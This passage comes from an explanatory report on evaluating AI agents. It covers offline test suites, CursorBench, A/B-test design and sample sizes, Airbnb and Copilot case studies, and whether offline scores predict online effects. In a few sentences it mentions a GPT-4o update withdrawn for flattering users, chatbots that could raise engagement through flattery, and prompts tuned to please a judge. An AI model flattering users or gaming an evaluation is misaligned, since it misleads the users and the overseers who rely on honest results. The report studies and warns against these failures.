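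All these formulas assume that the tasks are independent. Ten tasks adapted from one complaint provide less information than tasks adapted from ten separate ones, and ten failures caused by the same server running out of memory provide almost no information about the agent.

Picking the best of many versions inflates the score here, as it does on Chatbot Arena. If ten prompts were equally good on every task, the highest of their scores on 200 tasks would be nearly 3 points above the average, assuming the same rate of random changes. The team can correct for this by holding back some tasks and running only the chosen prompt on them.

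### How an overall score can hide a regression

Commey's prompt experiment shows why a team should look at different types of task separately. Qwen 2.5 7B had to answer from documents in 30 cases, extract data in a strict format in another 30, and follow other instructions in 30 more. Commey tested several prompts, including one with generic rules and a longer one meant as a full improvement.

| Cases passed by Qwen 2.5 7B | Original prompt | With generic rules | Full "improved" prompt |
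|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data (30) | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Answering from documents (30) | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Following other instructions (30) | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Total (90) | 50 | 48 | 65 |

The generic rules ruined the answers from documents but barely changed the total. The full prompt raised the total by 15 cases but also made those answers much worse. A team that judged the full prompt by its total would have released it and made the product worse for users who relied on it to answer from documents.

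The fall from 26 to 9 is too large to be noise between cases. If the generic rules fixed all four cases that the original prompt failed, they broke 21 others. However, Commey ran each case only once and generated half of the 30 from templates, so the cases are not fully independent. The graders looked for citation markers and expected words, and didn't check whether the answers were true. The same rules slightly improved the document answers of another model, Llama 3 8B, from 19 to 22, so they are not always harmful.

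The original experiment, from January 2026, was smaller and gave a different result for data extraction. It tested Llama 3 on 50 handwritten cases. With the improved prompt, the model's score fell from 20 to 18 out of 20 on extraction and from 14 to 12 out of 15 on answers from documents, but rose from 8 to 10 out of 15 on other instructions. All these changes could be due to chance. In the later experiment, the full prompt raised the same model's extraction score from 0 to 28 out of 30. The grader probably explains the difference, because the later one normally rejects any response with text around the data, which the original prompt often produced. A team should therefore rerun the old version whenever it changes a grader.

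### CursorBench

Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, has its own test suite, CursorBench. The tasks come from Cursor Blame, a feature that traces committed code (code saved to the project's history) back to the request that led the agent to write it. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that this supplies both a real request and a solution that somebody accepted. The shop could similarly link each refund that its staff confirmed or corrected to the conversation behind it.

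This collection method probably misses some important failures, because if the agent does so badly that the programmer gives up, there is no committed code to trace. The requests also come from Cursor's own engineers, who presumably know how to work with an agent better than most customers do.

The requests are short and vague. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, the median request has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 on public benchmarks. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual version. One task in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* consists of an error report and the word "fix".

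In another task, a programmer complains that a job reports failure after three attempts even though the second and third succeeded. The agent has to search logs that also contain unrelated warnings. The fault is in a separate program that converts the code before it runs. This fault makes the error from the first attempt carry over to the later ones.

Vague requests have many good solutions, so tests written for one particular solution could reject the others, as OpenAI found in SWE-bench. Cursor uses AI agents as graders instead. Jain calls their scoring reliable but doesn't report its sensitivity or specificity, so readers can't tell whether the graders favour some models' code.

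Cursor runs the agent on each task as it would run for customers, and repeats the whole suite several times to reduce noise. It also has smaller suites for particular behaviours, including one that tests whether the agent leaves the code alone when the user only asks a question. Similarly, the shop needs to test refunds that its agent should refuse.

Cursor renews the tasks every few months. The tasks in version 3 were about twice as large as those in the first version. Version 4.0 added long tasks such as investigating a problem, managing running jobs and following a design. According to Cursor's leaderboard, version 4.1 has since changed some instruction-following tasks and given the agents more time.

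Renewing the suite keeps it difficult, but as with Terminal-Bench, scores from different versions are not comparable. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026) reported that Grok 4.6 on its "extra high" setting led version 3.2 in August 2026 with 70.8%. The same model and setting scores 44.3% on version 4.1. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by almost the same amount, from 67.2% to 40.9%, which suggests the suite became harder for both.

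Jain reports that CursorBench's ranking of models agrees more closely with Cursor's online measures than public benchmark rankings do. This is plausible, because CursorBench's tasks and harness are much closer to those of Cursor's customers. But the published evidence is a chart without a correlation coefficient or margin of error, and Jain describes the online measures only in general terms.

CursorBench also separates models more widely than SWE-bench Multilingual does. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* uses Cursor's harness for both benchmarks, and seven models from other companies span 28 points on CursorBench and 12 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Wider gaps are easier to distinguish from noise. However, these gaps may partly reflect how well each model suits Cursor's harness, which matters to Cursor's customers but not to a team with a different product.

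### Who runs CursorBench

Cursor also sells its own model, Composer 2. In the report, it scored 61.3% on CursorBench, second only to GPT-5.4, but came fifth among the same models on SWE-bench Multilingual. Composer 2 may well be better at the work Cursor's customers need, since Cursor trained it on similar requests in its own harness. But Cursor also tracked CursorBench scores during training, which may have led it to make choices that suit the test. The report describes the suite as completely free of training contamination, while Jain says only that private tasks reduce the risk.

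Outsiders can't settle the question because they can't inspect the tasks. Epoch AI lists CursorBench scores, but it copies them from Cursor's leaderboard, so the listing is not independent confirmation.

The conflict of interest grew in August 2026, when SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, acquired Cursor. That month Elon Musk publicised Grok 4.6's first place, although it led the next model by only 0.3 points and Cursor warns on its leaderboard that small differences may not be statistically meaningful. Cursor sells a competing model and its owner sells another, so it is hard to accept the description in Anthropic's article of Cursor as "an unusually neutral judge" because it supports every major model.

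The current results show no obvious favouritism. Google's Gemini 4 Neon leads with 65.4%, and the best Grok entry is 22nd with 48.6%. Coverage may be a bigger problem. OpenAI had planned to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. It has extended the deadline without announcing a new date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). The newest OpenAI model on the leaderboard is GPT-5.6 Sol.

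The Cursor product has been called Grok Build since 30 November but keeps the same harness (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), so the new name is no reason to expect different scores. For most teams, Cursor's method of collecting tasks is more useful than its ranking of models.

### What an offline suite misses

A test suite built from complaints misses customers who gave up without complaining and problems that nobody has had yet. If the shop starts selling furniture, its refund agent may have to deal with items too large to post back, and it could fail at this despite a perfect score on tasks about kettles. Gupta and colleagues look for signs of such gaps in production data, such as lower satisfaction in one group of customers or more transfers to staff after a product launch. The team can turn each discovery into a new task, but only after some customers have had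 the problem.

Users may also dislike an answer that every grader accepts. Jain reports that Cursor's measurements on live users catch regressions where the agent's work looks correct to a grader but feels worse to the programmer. In the shop, a grader can confirm that the agent was right to refuse a refund on day 31 and explained the rule politely, but it can't determine whether the customer will accept the answer, write in again or demand to speak to a person.

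## Randomised experiments on live users

To learn how customers react to a new version of its refund agent, the shop has to let some of them use it and compare it fairly with the old version. Suppose it switches everyone to the new version on 1 December, and the share of refund requests resolved falls from 70% to 66%. The new version may be worse, but the drop could also be due to December's unwanted gifts, late parcels and first-time customers.

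An A/B test avoids this problem because it splits customers at random over the same weeks, so both halves have about the same mix of gifts and late parcels. Any difference in resolution then comes from the agent or from chance, and the shop can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

### Designing the test

The shop can avoid counting failures against the wrong version by assigning each customer, rather than each conversation, to a version. Otherwise, a customer whose refund goes wrong under the new version might write in again and get the old one, and the failure would count against the old version. The customer-support tests in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) assigned customers, and the researchers checked beforehand that the groups had similar traffic and rates of transfer to staff.

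The groups can still affect each other. If the new agent transfers more customers to staff, the queue gets longer for both groups, and the comparison understates the harm. The team should base margins of error on the number of customers rather than conversations. If each customer has four conversations whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, those four provide about as much information as two independent ones.

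The team needs to choose a primary measure before the test, because otherwise it can pick whichever measure happened to improve. The shop could count a request as resolved if the customer needs no transfer to staff and doesn't write in about it again within seven days. The team also needs guardrails, which are measures that must not get worse, such as waiting time, cost per conversation, complaints and refunds that break the policy.

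A test should run for whole weeks, since people who shop on Mondays may differ from those who shop on Saturdays. The shop then needs to wait seven more days to see whether the last customers write in again. The team should also fix the end date in advance. If it checks the results ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant difference, it will get a false positive about 19% of the time, instead of 5%, when there is no real difference.

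Counting the users in each group is a simple check on the assignment. In a 50/50 test with 10,000 users in one group and 9,500 in the other, a gap at least that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. The new version may be crashing before it records some users. If so, the comparison between the remaining users is no longer fair.

### How many users a test needs

For a measure that is either a success or a failure for each user, the usual rule of thumb is:

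n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of users in each group, p is the current success rate and d is the smallest difference the team wants to detect. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) give the general form of this rule, which assumes a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

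If the refund agent resolves 70% of requests, detecting a one-percentage-point change takes 16 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.01² = 33,600 users per group. Detecting a change half that size takes four times as many users.

| Smallest difference to detect | Users per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 336 |
| 5 points | 1,344 |
| 2 points | 8,400 |
| 1 point | 33,600 |
| 0.5 points | 134,400 |

A shop where 500 different customers ask for refunds each week would need more than two and a half years to detect a one-point change. In four weeks it could detect a change of about 6 points, enough to identify a much worse or much better version. For smaller changes, it would have to rely on offline tests and reading traces.

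Running a small test anyway can do harm. With 1,000 users per group, a difference has to be at least about 4 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true gain is one point, any significant gain the test finds will be at least about four times the true gain.

*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) discusses a website that tested two page designs on 157 visitors. The website reported that the new design had raised sales or sign-ups by 337%, from 3 out of 82 visitors to 12 out of 75. The result was statistically significant, but the test had only about a 3% chance of detecting a plausible improvement. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that such a result has a 63% chance of being false, even if a third of the ideas that companies test really work.

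### Copied traffic, staged release and side-by-side votes

Teams have three other ways to try a new version on real requests, and people sometimes confuse them with A/B tests.

| Method | What users see | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the new version on copied traffic | Only the old version's replies | Errors, cost, speed and changed decisions on the same requests | How users respond to the new replies |
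| Releasing to a small share first | A few users see the new version | Crashes and large, frequent faults | Small differences and rare faults |
| Showing two answers side by side | Both answers to one question | Which answer people prefer at that moment | What happens after they choose |
| A/B test | One version each | The average effect on users' results | Effects too small, rare or slow for the test |

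The new version must not be able to move money when it runs on copied traffic, so the shop has to simulate its payment system. The test also becomes less realistic after the first reply, because the recorded customer was answering the old agent. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) deals with this by generating only one new reply per past conversation. OpenAI used the method to predict how often new models would show 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst were off by a factor of about 10. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and that users may change what they ask once a new model is available.

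A small first release limits the damage from any faults. If 1,000 customers use the new version, a fault that affects one in 100 will affect about ten of them, but there is a 37% chance that a fault affecting one in 1,000 won't appear at all. The release is also a small A/B test if the shop picks these customers at random and compares them with the rest, but the comparison isn't fair if the shop starts with its own staff or with one country.

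Side-by-side votes suit chatbots better than refund agents, since the shop can't pay the same refund in two ways. They can also measure the effect of things other than the text, such as how the answer is delivered. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied compar:IA, a French government site similar to Chatbot Arena. When a visitor typed a prompt that a model had already answered, the site randomly either streamed a new answer (showing it as the model wrote it) or displayed a stored one almost at once.

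Showing an answer all at once instead of streaming it lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, excluding ties. Stored texts shown both ways won 57% of their votes when streamed and 29% when shown at once, and voters more often called the instant ones superficial or incorrect. Teams running such comparisons should therefore display both answers the same way.

### Airbnb's support assistant

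*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Airbnb used several of these methods in turn when it rebuilt its customer-support assistant. Airbnb replaced a system in which one large model decided what to do and wrote the reply with one in which a large model makes the decisions and a smaller model writes the reply.

Airbnb first ran its old and new systems on copied customer requests, while customers saw only the old system's replies. On about 1,000 turns, the old system referred to an invalid action, such as a cancellation option that didn't apply, 2.14% of the time. The new system never did, partly because other software blocks such replies. The comparison is convincing because both systems handled the same requests, but it couldn't show whether the new system would help customers solve more of their problems.

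Airbnb then released the new system gradually and ran an A/B test, assigning users at random. At the 5% stage, with about 1,330 users per group, the share of problems that customers solved without staff rose by 5.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to +12. With about 139,000 support sessions per group, the gain was about 1.8 points and clearly not due to chance. The two results are compatible, but a team relying on the first estimate would have expected nearly three times the benefit.

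Some effects were so large that they were clear even at the 5% stage. Replies offering to connect the customer to a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49% of turns. The share of customers actually transferred barely changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%, which suggests that the assistant was not making it harder to reach staff. Without this second measure, it would be hard to tell whether the drop in offers was good or bad.

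### GitHub Copilot

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes tests of a coding assistant that suggests edits as a programmer types. Microsoft's researchers assigned users at random, ran most tests for at least a week, and specified the target measures beforehand. In one test, they replaced two of the three models behind the suggestions with a single model. The average wait for a suggestion fell by 6.8%, and model output, measured in tokens, fell by 59%.

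None of the quality guardrails worsened significantly, but the researchers acknowledge that a non-significant difference doesn't prove two versions equal. The number of dismissed suggestions rose by 16%, with a 95% interval from −3% to +35%, so the data were compatible with a large increase in unwanted suggestions. A safer rule is to decide in advance how much worsening is tolerable, say 5%, and to release the change only if the whole interval is below that. This usually requires many more users.

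In another test, the researchers also removed the third model, which completed code at the cursor, and accepted suggestions fell by 22% (±11). They then trained the combined model to be better at this kind of completion.

The first phase of the project compared 14 candidate models without correcting the significance levels for the number of comparisons. Even if all 14 were exactly as good as the current version, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one looking significantly better on a given measure. As with offline tests, the team should retest the winner on fresh data, which here means new users.

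### Experiments that slowed a service down

A team can find out how much speed matters by making its product slower for a random group of users. This is much easier than making it faster, although saving a second may not have the same size of effect as adding one.

The best-known example is from Google's search engine. Brutlag (2009), in *Speed Matters for Google Web Search*, reports that a delay of 100 milliseconds reduced daily searches per user by 0.20%, and a delay of 400 milliseconds by 0.59%. The longer delay's effect grew from 0.44% in the first three weeks to 0.74% in the next three. In the five weeks after Google removed the delay, users who had experienced it still searched 0.21% less than the control group. According to the blog post *The Cost of Latency*, Bing ran a similar test with a two-second delay, which reduced searches per user by 1.8% and revenue per user by 4.3%.

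These results don't transfer directly to chatbots, where people are used to waiting several seconds. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, randomly assigned 240 people to a chatbot that started answering after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay didn't measurably change how people used the chatbot, but those who waited only 2 seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful and less useful. In a laboratory study of virtual agents, *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), longer delays instead made people less willing to talk to the agent again. Those delays were only 1.5 to 6.5 seconds, so people may expect faster replies from a virtual character than from a chat window.

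The participants in Tan's experiment also had tasks to finish, so they couldn't easily leave, whereas Chen and colleagues studied people who could. They used days when congestion at a provider made the model's answers slower than usual, because they had no deliberate slowdown to study. In 324,029 compar:IA conversations, doubling the wait lowered the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23%. Most of the drop was in the slowest fifth of conversations. Chen and colleagues also found an effect in the same direction in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies.

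Evidence from congestion is weaker than evidence from a random delay, because congestion could also change the answers. Still, it seems likely that a few extra seconds do a chatbot little harm and very long waits do more. Side-by-side votes wouldn't reveal this harm, since a delay that affects both answers gives neither an advantage.

### Measures that reward pleasing the user

A well-run A/B test can still pick the worse product if its primary measure is poor. A refund agent that approves every late request would probably get more thumbs-up ratings than one that politely applies the 30-day rule. A chatbot could win on return visits by flattering its users or by ending each answer with another question. Even Google's measure has this problem, because people may search more when the first results are bad. Repeated testing makes the problem worse, because each round keeps the changes that raised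 the measure, regardless of why they raised it.

Meta uses engagement as the main measure of success for its character chatbots, according to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had looked good in A/B tests but made the model flatter users.

One remedy is to measure something that happens later and matters more to the user. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) reports a month-long test of a property-search assistant that counted scheduled visits as well as clicks. Visits rose by 4.8%, which is better evidence of useful recommendations than clicks alone, though a visit can still waste the user's time. The shop could check whether customers complain or dispute a payment within 60 days. Waiting for later outcomes makes tests slower, and rarer outcomes are harder to measure precisely.

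Using several measures also helps. Jain writes that the team at Cursor looks for consistent movement across several signals instead of optimising one. The Copilot tests counted how much accepted code was still there five minutes later. A suggestion that merely looks good is less likely to last that long. But measures based on users' reactions can all rise when a product flatters its users, so at least one measure should check the result independently, such as a count of refunds that broke the policy. More measures also mean more false alarms. With ten independent guardrails, a harmless change will appear to cause a statistically significant decline in at least one of them 22% of the time.

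The third remedy is to let human reviewers block a release. Before expanding its new assistant, Airbnb had 28 people review 1,173 conversations. One version under development passed the checks on correctness and support from sources but failed a risk check, and Airbnb did not release it more widely. In the Copilot project, two candidates met all the numerical criteria, including those of the A/B test, but testers who tried them then found that they made suggestions too often, inserted code in the wrong place and duplicated code.

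The objection is right about approval and return visits, but it is a reason to keep random assignment and choose better measures. Of the three remedies, review has the clearest evidence, because at both companies it stopped versions that had passed on the metrics. Reviewers may like flattering answers too, so they need written criteria.

### Rare harms, slow effects and causes

An A/B test estimates the average effect of a change on the measures the team chose, and that average can improve even when some users are worse off. For example, if the chance of resolution rises by 2 points for 90% of customers and falls by 8 points for the rest, the average rises by one point. The team can analyse groups separately, but each has fewer users. In one analysis of Airbnb's test, the share of turns in which the assistant transferred a user who had asked to speak to a person fell by 2.4 points overall,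 a clear result. It fell by 4.3 points among French speakers, but that drop could have been chance because the group had only 333 turns.

Rare harms are even harder to detect. Suppose the new refund agent pays one customer in 20,000 twice. A group of 33,600 customers would contain fewer than two such cases on average, and there is a 19% chance it would contain none. Even two cases would not stand out statistically, so the shop should search its payment records for double refunds directly.

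Slow effects can appear after the test ends. The growing loss in Google's experiment would have looked smaller in a one-week test. In the shop, customers might take months to discover that the new agent is easy to persuade, and false claims would rise only then.

Finally, an experiment that finds a difference between two versions doesn't show which part of the change caused it. Airbnb changed the models' roles, their instructions, their training and the way its servers ran them. The 90th percentile of waiting time for English speakers also fell from 9.4 to 7.3 seconds. Customers may have solved more problems because of better decisions, better replies or shorter waits.

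A team can learn more by changing one thing at a time. Cursor ran an experiment without its semantic search tool, which finds code by meaning, and found that the tool mattered most for questions about large codebases. The shop could test a new wording for refusals while keeping the model and the refund rules the same.

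## Studies of whether offline gains predict online gains

The shop can run 20 new prompts through its offline suite in an afternoon, but each A/B test takes weeks. Releasing any version that scored higher offline, without an A/B test, would save a lot of time. Whether this is wise depends on how offline gains relate to online effects. The offline gain is the new version's score on the offline suite minus the old version's. The online effect is the difference between the two versions that a sufficiently large A/B test would find.

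Few changes bring a clear benefit, which makes their online effect hard to predict. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that only about 12% of the company's A/B tests end in the release of a change with a positive result.

### Why an accurate judge is not enough

Suppose the shop's judge's grades match the staff's on every reply, and two new prompts each raise the share of correct replies by 2 points. One of them also makes refusals blunter, so more customers demand to speak to a person. The two prompts would then have opposite effects online despite equal offline gains, even though the judge graded every reply correctly.

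An offline gain can fail to predict whether a change will help users, even when the score is closely tied to their results. In an example constructed by Schultzberg, every change affects users only through the score, but raising the score helps users in half of the experiments and harms them in the other half.

A test that ranks models correctly may still be useless for comparing small changes, such as two prompts for the same model. Schultzberg illustrates this by combining two groups of changes, one of which is better than the other both offline and online. Within each group, offline gains do not predict online gains, but across both groups the squared correlation is 0.81.

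### How noise hides the relationship

To find out whether its offline gains predict online gains, a team needs a record of past changes, with the offline gain and A/B result of each. The squared correlation between the two is the share of the variation in A/B results that a linear fit on offline gains accounts for. Random error in both measurements makes the relationship look weaker than it is.

Schultzberg illustrates this with an invented support agent that has 200 past changes. Their true offline gains have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the suite measures each gain with a standard error of 1 point. Their true online effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and each A/B test has a standard error of 0.3 points. Then:

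observed squared correlation = true squared correlation × S × T

Here S is the variance of the true offline gains divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance, and T is the same fraction for online effects. In the example, S is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8 and T is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. A true squared correlation of 0.6 therefore appears as 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24. A team that saw 0.24 might give up on its offline suite even though the main problem was that its A/B tests were too small.

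Before calculating the correlation, the team can correct for this by subtracting the noise variance, which it knows from its margins of error. In Schultzberg's simulations, this removed most of the bias, but individual estimates still varied a lot. With 200 changes, a true correlation of 0.5 and as much noise as signal in both columns, the typical error was about 0.17.

### Release, drop or test

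Schultzberg uses the corrected relationship to build a rule for deciding which changes need an A/B test. The team first chooses a risk it can accept, such as 10%. It releases a change without an A/B test if the chance that the change fails to help is at most 10%, and drops it if the chance that it helps is at most 10%. It runs A/B tests on all other changes.

To calculate these chances, he assumes that the true effects follow a normal distribution. The prediction is then a straight line:

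expected online effect = average online effect + slope × (measured offline gain − average offline gain)

In the example, the average online effect is 0.05 points, the average offline gain is 0.5 points and the slope is about 0.093. The actual online effect varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. These figures give the following odds.

| Measured offline gain | Expected online effect | Chance that the change helps | Decision |
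|---|---|---|---|
| −3.02 points | −0.28 points | 10% | Drop |
| 0 | 0.00 | 51% | A/B test |
| +1 point | +0.10 | 67% | A/B test |
| +2 points | +0.19 | 81% | A/B test |
| +2.94 points | +0.28 | 90% | Release |

The rule releases 14% of changes and drops 6%, so the team still has to run A/B tests on four changes out of five. That is a modest reduction in testing, given that the offline suite's scores correlate fairly strongly with users' results. But the changes the rule releases improve the outcome by 0.38 points on average, and only about 5% of them fail to help, because most are well above the threshold.

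If the relationship is weaker, with a true squared correlation of 0.3 instead of 0.6, the threshold for release rises to 4.84 points and the rule settles only 3% of changes. Halving the suite's standard error lowers the original threshold from 2.94 to 2.36 points. If the team's average change lowered the outcome by 0.1 points instead of raising it by 0.05, the same formula would require an offline gain of about 4.6 points to release a change without an online test.

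In practice, a team must also estimate all these quantities from its own past changes. Schultzberg simulated this with an accepted risk of 5%. The share of released changes that failed to help averaged less than 5%, but it exceeded 5% in a fifth of the simulated histories with 100 past changes and in 6% of those with 400.

Mixing different kinds of change is riskier. In another simulation, offline gains predicted online effects well for prompt edits (0.72) but hardly at all for model changes (0.02). A rule based on both kinds, again with an accepted risk of 5%, released about a tenth of the model changes, and 10.6% of those failed to help. A rule based on model changes alone would have sent them all to an A/B test. Schultzberg sensibly advises teams to define their categories before looking at the data, but splitting changes into categories leaves fewer past changes to learn from in each.

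### Why the rule needs random audits

Once the team adopts the rule, it stops running A/B tests on the changes it releases or drops, so it no longer learns whether large offline gains still help users. Those gains may stop helping if, for example, developers keep rewriting the prompt until it gets a high score from the judge.

Schultzberg simulated such a breakdown, in which offline gains above 2 points began to make users' results worse. The simulated team kept releasing about 19 of every 150 changes without an A/B test, and 31% of those failed to help, although the team had accepted a risk of 10%. It still ran A/B tests on changes with middling offline gains, but these detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulation runs.

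The remedy is to run A/B tests anyway on a random sample of releases. When the simulated team audited 40% of its releases this way, it detected the breakdown in 96% of runs. These audits cause little delay, because the team can release the change to most users and keep a small random group on the old version. But they use up part of the saving. In the earlier example, auditing 40% of releases would cut the share of changes decided without an A/B test from about 20% to 14%.

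### When the score and the outcome differ

Schultzberg tried the method on 183 real experiments from a public archive. They were run by Upworthy, a US media site that showed random groups of readers different headlines for the same article. He used one pair of headlines from each experiment. GPT-4o-mini rated every headline five times, from 0 to 100, for how clearly it told readers what they would get. The online outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

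The corrected squared correlation was 0.023, so differences in the ratings accounted for about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. An estimated 93% of the variation in the rating differences and 74% of the variation in the click results was real, so noise does not explain the weak correlation. The rating gain required for release came out at 134 points, but the largest possible gain is 100, so every change went to an A/B test.

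This is weak evidence against offline tests in general, because the judge scored how informative headlines were, while readers chose whether to click. A headline that withholds the point of the story would get a low rating from this judge but might still get more clicks by making readers curious. Schultzberg acknowledges that a judge that targeted clicks might have done better. Still, the experiment illustrates that precision doesn't help when an offline test measures the wrong thing, and that his rule defaults to A/B tests when the offline score is uninformative.

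*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) uses the same archive to study language models as substitutes for human readers. The models' raw outputs recovered only 39% of the headlines' effect on people. Calibration, which uses human results to learn how to convert the models' outputs into predictions, closed the gap. The outputs therefore contained useful information about readers' reactions. But calibration requires human results from similar experiments, and without new human data nobody can check whether it still holds for a new kind of change.

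### Judges that try to pick the winner

An alternative is to skip the quality score and ask an AI judge directly which version will win. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tested this on 330 A/B tests of web pages. Dooskin gave screenshots of both versions to Gemini 3 Flash, which voted 16 to 20 times on each pair. Its agreement with the recorded winners was 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the 150 tests with a statistically significant winner, agreement was 0.11, which could be luck.

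As with Nubank's judges, the percentage of correct answers would have been misleading, because the new version won about three quarters of the tests in this collection. The judge was right in 75.8% of one group of 33 unanimous verdicts, but always choosing the new version would have been right in 93.9% of them.

The judge seemed to do better when Dooskin ignored its close votes. When he counted only votes at least as lopsided as 16 to 4, its predictions covered 49% of the tests, and their agreement with significant results rose to 0.31. However, he had examined several cut-offs, and the 95% interval ran from 0.03 to 0.56. He had also preregistered a stricter check on tests he had not used to calibrate the method. The unanimous verdicts on those tests scored −0.10, but there were only 33 of them, too few to confirm or refute the method.

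Using more judges would not have helped much. Two models agreed with each other at 0.74, and two prompts at 0.88, but each agreed with the real winners at only about 0.2. The judges apparently applied similar standards for what makes a good web page, and so did people. Fifteen experienced practitioners agreed with one another at 0.53 but picked the winner 48.5% of the time. *LOLA (2024)* similarly reports that survey respondents did not do significantly better than guessing on pairs of Upworthy headlines.

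Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells AI-based predictions of this kind and would have benefited from a better result. The negative findings are therefore more credible than the tentative evidence that confident votes are reliable.

### Meta's predictions of engagement

A predictor trained on real users' behaviour did much better. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) collected 489 comparisons from 27 A/B tests at Meta, each between a new version of a conversational assistant and the existing one. They trained a classifier on past conversations to estimate how likely a user was to start a new session within six hours. They then ran each version on a fixed set of 4,832 conversations and compared the average estimates.

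Their combined predictor adds three other facts available before the A/B test, including whether the new version's underlying model belongs to a higher, lower or equal capability tier. Li and colleagues fixed the formula before applying it to later experiments, where the outcome was the seven-day change in engagement. They made all the offline predictions before users saw the new versions, but chose how to analyse the results afterwards.

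For each comparison, the predictor can call a rise, call a fall or make no call. Precision is the share of its calls that the A/B test confirms with a significant result in the same direction. Recall is the share of significant A/B results that it called correctly. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × correct calls / (all calls + significant A/B results)

The last 113 comparisons came from eight experiments, and 68 of them had significant A/B results. The combined predictor made 75 calls on these comparisons, 58 of them correct, so its F1 was 2 × 58 / (75 + 68), or 81.1%.

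| Comparisons | Predictor | Calls | Correct | Wrong direction | Significant A/B results | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (113) | Classifier alone | 72 | 24 | 31 | 68 | 34.3% |
| All (113) | Combined | 75 | 58 | 0 | 68 | 81.1% |
| Different tiers (35) | Classifier alone | 32 | 1 | 31 | 35 | 3.0% |
| Different tiers (35) | Combined | 33 | 33 | 0 | 35 | 97.1% |
| Same tier (78) | Classifier alone | 40 | 23 | 0 | 33 | 63.0% |
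| Same tier (78) | Combined | 42 | 25 | 0 | 33 | 66.7% |

The combined predictor made 34 more correct predictions than the classifier alone, 32 of them in comparisons between tiers. An earlier batch of 90 comparisons suggests why. In the 22 that were between tiers, the classifier got the direction wrong every time, while knowing the tier was enough to get it right every time. Much of the overall improvement therefore came from knowing the tiers, which a team does before it runs any offline test.

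The classifier did help on an older set of 84 comparisons, however. Versions of the predictor scored 48.2% using only the tier, 63.9% using only the classifier, and 77.7% using both.

The results within a tier matter most in practice, because Meta uses the predictor to choose between stages of a model's training and between sets of standing instructions, and these choices mostly involve models of the same tier. In the two later batches, the combined predictor made 54 predictions within a tier, and the A/B tests confirmed 25 of them. For the other 29, no test found a significant effect in the opposite direction, so some of those predictions may have been right about effects too small for the tests to detect. The predictor is accurate enough for deciding which version to test first, but not for releasing a version untested.

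The comparisons are also not fully independent, because several versions in one experiment often share a control group. Weighting every experiment equally lowers the combined predictor's F1 on the last batch to 63.0%.

Li and colleagues also scored five other offline evaluators used at Meta, a mix of model judges and rule-based checks, on 157 comparisons. The best reached an F1 of 46.7%, compared with 72.4% for the combined predictor. If those evaluators were designed to measure quality, this may be another instance of the Upworthy problem, because a better answer doesn't necessarily bring a user back sooner.

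Engagement is also a doubtful target, for the same reason as Google's count of searches. A user may return within six hours because the first answer was wrong. Li and colleagues say that engagement is not the same as users' welfare, and they leave release decisions to A/B tests and human review. A better predictor of engagement would help a team find engaging versions faster, including those that waste people's time.

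### Fewer cases, longer conversations

Meta's study also describes a useful method for building an offline suite. A model judge read past conversations to find points where a weak and a strong assistant would probably respond differently. The new version of the assistant answered at each of these points, and a simulated user continued the conversation.

With 250 of these well-chosen cases, each continued for three turns, the classifier scored four answers per case, or 1,000 in total, and its F1 was 79.8%. Scoring one answer in each of 1,000 cases gave 68.2%, and scoring one answer in each of the 5,000 available cases gave 77.6%. (These figures use a more lenient version of F1, so they are not comparable with the 81.1%.) In a suite of 1,000 cases, F1 peaked at 81.9% after three turns and fell to 76.2% after eight.

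For the shop, this suggests testing what happens after the agent refuses a refund or asks for an order number, instead of adding hundreds of similar opening messages. But Li and colleagues measured the benefit on the same 130 comparisons they used to choose the best settings. On a broader set of 218 comparisons, three extra turns raised F1 by 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to +23.7, so the benefit is plausible but uncertain.

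### Customer-support agents at Nubank

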